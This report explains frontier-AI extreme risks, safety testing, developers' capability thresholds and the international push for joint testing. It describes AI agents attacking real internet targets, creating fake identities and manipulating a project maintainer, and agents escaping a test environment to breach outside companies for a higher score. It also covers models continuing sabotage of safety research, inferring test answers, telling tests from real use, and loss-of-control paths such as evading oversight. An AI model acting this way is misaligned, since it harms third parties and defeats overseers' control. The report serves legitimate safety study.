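# Extreme risks from frontier AI and the international case for coordinated safety research and testing

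## What frontier models, extreme risks and safety tests are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and people use them to write software, analyse data and do research. Governments and the companies say these models could also contribute to disasters, such as a man-made pandemic or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. Several governments have therefore set up institutes to test the models for danger, and since 2023 they have been discussing how much of that work to do together.

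### The basic terms

The term "frontier model" has no precise boundary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) applies it to models that approach or exceed the average ability of the best existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The definition includes novelty because researchers understand new models less well. GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is an example. As of December 2026, models of this class help to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without step-by-step human guidance. At launch, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

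An AI agent is a model that can act as well as answer. UN News, in *AI explained*, describes agents as systems that plan tasks, use digital tools, write software and finish complex assignments with little or no human oversight. OpenAI's staff ran Astra this way in a laboratory. They told it to break into a widely used web browser and gave it the source code and some standard research tools. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had one for the official release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

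Astra is a closed model, meaning that OpenAI keeps its weights private and customers use it over the internet. Weights are the numbers set during training, and nobody can run a model without them. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, according to the US standards agency NIST. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it matters how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

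Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI plans against a criminal using Astra to write an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used program.

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, in a hacking exercise in July 2026, UK AISI told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The testers left live internet access on so that the agents could download tools, but they authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, as OpenAI explained afterwards. Across 122 attempts, UK AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst instance, an agent running on Mythos 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate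 the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the passages of its technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The testers wanted the agents to retrieve the flag, but not by attacking real targets.

An extreme risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also count severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. One example would be a pandemic that began with a pathogen a model had helped a small group to build. Shevlane and colleagues exclude harm from models that are simply bad at important jobs, because existing tests already deal with it. They also exclude harm that depends mostly on how AI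 interacts with the wider economy and society, because tests of a single model reveal less about it.

### What a safety test can measure

Safety tests, usually called "evaluations", are meant to measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold.

Tests of dangerous capability measure only what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues list nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception and help with acquiring weapons. Testers usually need human scores for comparison. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with errors planted in them, and write three questions about each. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test. OpenAI set its warning threshold at the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%. This result is evidence of the model's knowledge, but it is weaker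 evidence of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, because no novices did laboratory work in the test.

A model that refuses to answer can seem less capable than it is. Developers therefore often give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or no safeguards to test, as NIST noted in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

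Tests of tendency put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and record whether it does. In April 2026 UK AISI published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a study that placed four Anthropic models, two of them pre-release versions, in 297 scenarios where each worked as a research agent inside an AI company. Other AI models graded the transcripts and people reviewed them. None of the four sabotaged the research unprompted. UK AISI then gave the models a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

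Safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include refusals trained into the model, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that can lead to a ban. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single refusal rate overstates the protection, because attackers can try again. In another of its tests, OpenAI therefore counts a defence over *n* attempts as a success only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently had a 91.5% chance of being refused, the chance of the model refusing ten in a row would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. This calculation shows why the number of attempts matters, but it doesn't estimate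 Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has filters outside the model.

Shevlane and colleagues connect these measurements with a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A developer who still wants to release it needs strong evidence that its safeguards will hold and that it will behave as intended.

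### One model's tests, from access to report

Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI began by giving outside testers checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, on terms that varied a good deal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got one version that does not refuse dangerous biology requests and two with safeguards on. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had access for three days in all. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a version that let it read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers.

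A tester then has to decide what to look for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers defining the objective and picking suitable tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out the model's full ability, and keeping logs good enough to find mistakes. UK AISI based its objective for Astra on recent cases of agents attacking real open-source projects. It built a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach anything real.

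Models behave differently from run to run, so UK AISI ran the exercise about a thousand times. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI had tested for a similar tendency by planting decoy systems next to very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of those tests and Astra in none. Both findings can be correct because the set-ups differ, but OpenAI's result alone would have given readers too favourable a picture of Astra.

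The security company Irregular tested the capability of Astra on 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

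Evaluators have to read the transcripts after a test, and what they find can change how they interpret the score. UK AISI found that Astra's chain of thought often mentioned that the exercise might be a simulation, but AISI could not tell how much this affected the attacks. OpenAI's staff retired a biology test after finding that a variable name contained "single_true", from which some earlier checkpoints had inferred how many of the answers were right.

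The findings then went into two reports. OpenAI's internal report included details that might help attackers, and its Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation to the company's leadership, who judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The public report, called the system card, contains summaries of what the outside testers found. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. "Critical" is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or government says that stronger safeguards are needed. After the launch, on 28 September, UK AISI published its finding that Astra carries out these unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

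### Where the idea came from

Very few tests looked for extreme risks when Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published their paper in May 2023. They wanted test results to guide decisions throughout a model's life. Developers would test weaker models before a big training run, test again at intervals during it, and delay or pause if the results were bad enough. Outside researchers and independent auditors would also get access before release, and testing would continue afterwards because users find uses that nobody foresaw. Government testing has since become routine. UK AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

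*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gave more weight to loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It first appeared in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024. The paper argues that a capable agent could end up with goals nobody chose, because developers train models by rewarding a measurable signal that never quite captures what they want, and the training data never cover every situation a model will meet. If the agent were also good at hacking and persuasion, it might copy itself to other servers or win people over before anyone could stop it. The paper also warns that people could lose control if companies and armies hand decisions to AI because checking its work would put them at a disadvantage to competitors that have stopped doing so.

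They also warned that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that the ability is absent, because a slightly different setting or further training may bring it out. They concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits. They asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify in advance the safety measures a company will take if a model has a given ability. They also called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI has since acted on an if-then commitment, delaying parts of Astra's development and release in 2026 while it strengthened the model's safeguards.

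Governments were building their own machinery over the same years.

- **November 2023.** The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The nations there commissioned a series of scientific reports, the latest of which is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with more than 100 other experts.
- **May 2024.** A second summit, in Seoul, produced an agreement to cooperate on the science of AI safety.
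- **November 2024.** Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member.
- **2025.** The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who assess evidence and have no regulatory role. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.
- **December 2025.** The Network took its present name, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* on 9 December, after a meeting in San Diego the week before.
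- **Autumn 2026.** New statements came from companies and public bodies. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and on 12 October UK AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need.

People disagree about what countries should do next. Some want governments to test frontier models jointly and share safety research, because they think a dangerous model in one country endangers the rest. Others think cooperation between institutes is too weak and want an international institution. Others would keep models and testing under national control and make only narrow agreements with rivals. Some critics think it is a mistake to prioritize extreme risks.

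## Which extreme risks governments and companies name

Governments and frontier companies have published lists of the disasters they think AI could contribute to. Most include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The lists differ more on mass manipulation and concentration of power, and on how bad an outcome must be to count.

### The official lists

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems in keeping it under control. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation.

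The same summit led to the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The report covers "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI, which include fraud, unreliable systems and lost jobs as well as the extreme risks. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

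The experts concluded in February 2026 that AI's abilities had kept improving, though unevenly, and that attackers were already using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose the wrong measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence.

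The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a wider scope. It assesses opportunities as well as risks, and its subjects range from economics and security to human rights, culture and child safety, according to UN News. The panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, the UN (2026) said the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

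The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more direct effect on companies, because they can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on safety must assess its most capable models for four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks on a similar scale.

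The companies' frameworks are narrower and tie most risks to a level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses version 2's three risk categories and its two levels, High and Critical.

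The table compares the seven lists. The UN panel sorts its report by broad subject, so its row gives the subjects closest to each column.

| List | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control and AI research | Manipulation and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Biotechnology; cybersecurity | Unintended problems of control | Disinformation |
| International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | Influence and manipulation |
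| UN panel, 2026 | Security, systems and environment | Management, governance and reliability | Human rights, information and democracy |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence | Loss of control, including through self-improvement | Harmful manipulation; concentration of power as a further example |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Shifts in the global balance of power, as a result of automated research |
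| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyberattacks | Stealth and situational awareness; AI research | Harmful manipulation, marked exploratory |

### How each risk could lead to disaster

The claimed path to harm from biological and chemical weapons starts with people who want to cause mass harm but lack the expertise. A model would explain the work and help them recover when a step failed. They would then have to get materials and equipment, produce the weapon in a laboratory and release it. If the weapon was infectious, the disease would also have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it. AI mostly supplies knowledge on this path, so people have to supply the intent, the materials and the laboratory work. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a possible exception, in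 which a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process without human intervention.

A cyberattack depends much less on the physical world. A model could find an unknown flaw in software that a power company or hospital uses, write code to exploit it, and get into the network. It would then have to reach the systems that keep the service running and disrupt them for long enough to hurt people. A person could direct each step, or give an AI agent the goal and let it work alone. Whether the attack becomes a disaster depends partly on factors such as how quickly the operator installs security fixes and whether staff can run the service by hand. Defenders can use AI too, which is one reason Google DeepMind gives for not recommending even stronger protection against theft for models that reach its cyber level.

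Loss of control doesn't require an attacker, but a misaligned model would need the skill to get around oversight and a role that gave it access to something important. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where models already do much of the work. An agent there could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Staff might then give more authority to a more capable model with the same hidden problem. Google DeepMind watches for the two abilities this would take, which it calls situational awareness (finding and using details of the setting the model is running in) and stealth (getting around basic oversight). People would also have to give the model access and computing power and fail to notice what it was doing.

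Automated AI research, though not a disaster in itself, is a concern because it could create a loop in which a model does research that produces a better model, and the better model does the next round faster. Anthropic warns that all the other threats on its list could then develop very quickly. A shortage of chips, electricity or time to run experiments could slow the loop.

The companies measure this loop in different ways. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research automation has probably helped to double the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. OpenAI's High level is easier to reach, because a model need only help the company's researchers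 as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at that level in November 2026 and rated GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Large-scale manipulation would begin with a model that can reliably change what people believe and do. Someone would use it on a large population, or on a few people who make very important decisions, and the changed behaviour would lead to serious harm, such as violence or a corrupted election. The model can write the messages and hold the conversations, but the manipulator also needs a way to reach people. Those people have to pay attention and act, and journalists, courts and election officials have to fail to correct the damage. Google DeepMind (2026) tests the early part of this path in experiments.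 Its researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They then measure attitudes and behaviour again.

A company, government or small group could concentrate power without breaking into any systems. It would control models far ahead of everyone else's and use them for work that now needs many people, including research, surveillance and military planning. Ordinarily, those people can refuse to cooperate with a leader who abuses power. If AI did their jobs, the leader would need fewer of them and could use the advantage to weaken elections, courts or rival states. This path also depends heavily on money, chips, legal authority and armed force, and it requires that the people and institutions able to object don't do so in time.

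### How a capability threshold works

Companies use capability thresholds to put if-then commitments into practice. Google DeepMind first identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It uses those abilities as the threshold, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level".

Because a model may improve between assessments, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the critical level. Its testers run early-warning evaluations, giving the model tools and extra computing time that a real user might add. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff look more closely and draw up a response plan. They may also move the threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level. If the model has reached the critical level, they write a safety case, and the company's reviewers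 must judge the remaining risk acceptable before a general release.

A company can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, and it also requires them during development for a model that reaches Critical. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on a model's abilities, how much people rely on it and what it can access, so the same model could be below the threshold when used for chat and above it when running a company's research.

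The companies also take their competitors into account. When judging whether a release is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did. The current version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

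Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. One is when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

These conditions are part of the case for international coordination. Google DeepMind also argues that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are good enough, and wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers do not compete by lowering their safety standards.

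### One risk through three frameworks: biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for help to people with limited expertise or resources, but they word it differently:

- **Anthropic:** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.
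- **OpenAI:** The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is the High level.
- **Google DeepMind:** The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift in set scenarios to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold covers radiological and nuclear weapons too.

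A model could meet one company's threshold but not another's. For example, OpenAI's threshold covers creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. Google DeepMind also has a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI set a second threshold for new weapons. A model would meet Anthropic's if it could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred world leaders in the field. Such a team might have millions of dollars and several people with recent PhDs. The model would have to fill the specialist's role from design to release, for a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this wording in May to match more closely the threat it is concerned about. OpenAI's Critical level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, as well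 as the fully automated laboratory work described above.

No framework sets a pass mark for these thresholds. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show whether a model has reached one, and sets out its evidence and reasoning in regular risk reports. OpenAI ran separate groups of tests for High and Critical on GPT-6.2, along with some exploratory ones. In one of these, the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read the answers. In another exploratory test, the research group Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check the results. These tests measure scientific ability,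 and OpenAI still has to judge how much that ability would help an attacker.

Once a model crosses the threshold, two kinds of safeguard apply. The first is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. Anthropic filters out such help, exempts some trusted users from the filters, and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The second protects the model's weights from theft, since a thief could make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Google DeepMind recommends background checks, teams that watch for disloyal staff, and practice attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers. It doesn't ask for defences against the most capable spies at this level, because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to carry out such sophisticated thefts.

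SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how these layers work together. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. With the separate biological filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The filters would therefore have made up for the early model's weakness, but the model would rarely have refused anyone who got around them.

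Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models under these safeguards. Anthropic first applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as High for biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also rates both GPT-6.2 models High, one level below Critical. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, a warning that the critical level may be near. These decisions do not establish that a novice could make a weapon with any of the models.

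### Where the lists disagree

The companies differ most clearly on manipulation. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025. The framework now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company deals with persuasion through its terms of use instead.

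In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the argument unconvincing. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The blogger accepted that society would have to respond to such a model, but argued that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

Google DeepMind still lists manipulation, but calls the research new and its threshold exploratory. It too thinks the harm would come slowly enough for society to defend itself, but concludes only that the most costly security measures aren't justified. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation. Its framework covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it addresses other concerns in its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

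In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU's code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the EU's code requires companies to assess. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation for regulators, although it does not include it on its own list of the most serious risks.

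No company has a threshold for concentration of power. The EU's code mentions it only as an example of a further risk to consider. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a related warning at the launch of the UN panel's report, saying that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. The frameworks don't explain why they omit this risk. The reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for leaving out wider social harms would also apply here, since testing a single model can't show who will control it or whether anyone could stop them.

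Anthropic comes closest to covering the risk. It wants a threshold for automated research partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For models that reach that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop a company's own staff, including its chief executive, from misusing them.

The companies also disagree about cyberattacks. OpenAI has rated a model Critical in this area alone, while Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, even though its Mythos models are strong at hacking. They set different bars for harm too. OpenAI counts an outcome as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for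 a week could meet OpenAI's definition but fall well short of Anthropic's.

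## The case for joint testing and shared safety research

A company's framework covers only that company's models, and a national institute can test only the models it can access. Supporters of joint testing therefore want willing governments to agree on common tests, share the results and warn one another about serious incidents. They don't think this has to wait for a treaty or for every major power to join.

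Supporters of joint testing and shared safety research argue that harm from a model can cross borders, and that competition puts any developer that stops to test at a disadvantage. They also expect pooled work to cost less, produce comparable results, and help countries that have no leading AI company.

### What governments and company leaders want

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They called on companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise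 and trusted evaluations. They also went beyond joint testing by asking UN members to explore creating an international institution. A day later, 21 countries had signed, but not the US, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The UK was already cooperating with one of the signatories, Canada, under a partnership that dates from 2024. The two governments renewed it on 13 October (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They will work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange findings on new capabilities, risks and test methods. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with the US, Australia and New Zealand. The governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but have not yet committed to either.

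The Paris Declaration of 9 November has companies among its signatories as well as governments. The full text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

- **A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** The signatories will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results.
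- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose known risks and keep the means to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- **Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories want companies and governments to classify incidents in the same way and report serious ones quickly. They will explore whether a new mechanism for this would help.

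The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Dutch text also adds verification to the areas that need immediate results.

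US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but the US did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, so two signatories could get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions about release.

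Company leaders had made similar proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of vital infrastructure could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. After that, he wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

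The UK's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that his government would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The company leaders' position is less international than their UN speeches suggest. Earlier in the summer, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for independent testing before release, and all three wanted a single standards body led by the US, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

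### Harm that crosses borders

A dangerous model can hurt people far from the company that built it. An infectious disease spreads with travellers, and a flaw in a popular program exists wherever people have installed the program. People in any country can run an open-weight model if they have the computing power. A government that tests only its own companies' models leaves its people exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere. The Paris signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a similar point to the Security Council.

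Supporters most often cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

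The breach is good evidence that agents can get out of a developer's systems and into someone else's. It is weaker evidence that they can do this across national borders, because Hugging Face is an American company too, and nobody has tested Amodei's forecast. UK AISI's hacking exercise in the same month is more relevant to borders, because an American model in a British government test tried to manipulate a project on an American site without having to cross any barrier between the two countries.

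Critics can accept this argument and still doubt that the governments willing to cooperate are the ones whose participation matters. Companies in the US and China build most frontier models, and neither government signed in Paris. If an untested model from outside the group caused a disaster, members would suffer the harm despite having paid for careful testing.

Supporters have a partial answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not, so the group can get access to some of the most capable American models. Anyone can download open-weight models, so the group can also test those without permission, as UK AISI has done with two Chinese ones. If members learned that an open-weight model could attack hospital software, they could start repairing the software at once, whatever the developer's government thought. But neither kind of access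 covers a closed model whose developer refuses to share it, and members might not know that such a model existed while only the developer's staff were using it.

### Why competition punishes testing

Testing takes time, and a developer may lose customers and investors to a competitor that skips it. In a July 2026 petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. They urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow every developer. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

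A simple game makes the argument more exact. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real risk. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to test a new model properly or rush it out. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both test, 10% if one rushes and 18% if both rush. Each developer loses an amount L in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

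A developer's payoff is its share of the prize minus the probability of catastrophe times L. If L is 200, a developer that rushes alone gets 90 − (0.10 × 200) = 70.

| Choices | Probability of catastrophe | Payoffs if L = 200 | Payoffs if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 2% | 46 each | 30 each |
| One rushes | 10% | Rusher 70, tester −10 | Rusher −10, tester −90 |
| Both rush | 18% | 14 each | −130 each |

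When L is 200, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 46 if the other tests, and 14 instead of −10 if the other rushes. Both therefore rush and get 14 each, although they would have got 46 each if both had tested. When L is 1,000, each does better by testing. It gets 30 instead of −10 if the other tests, and −90 instead of −130 if the other rushes.

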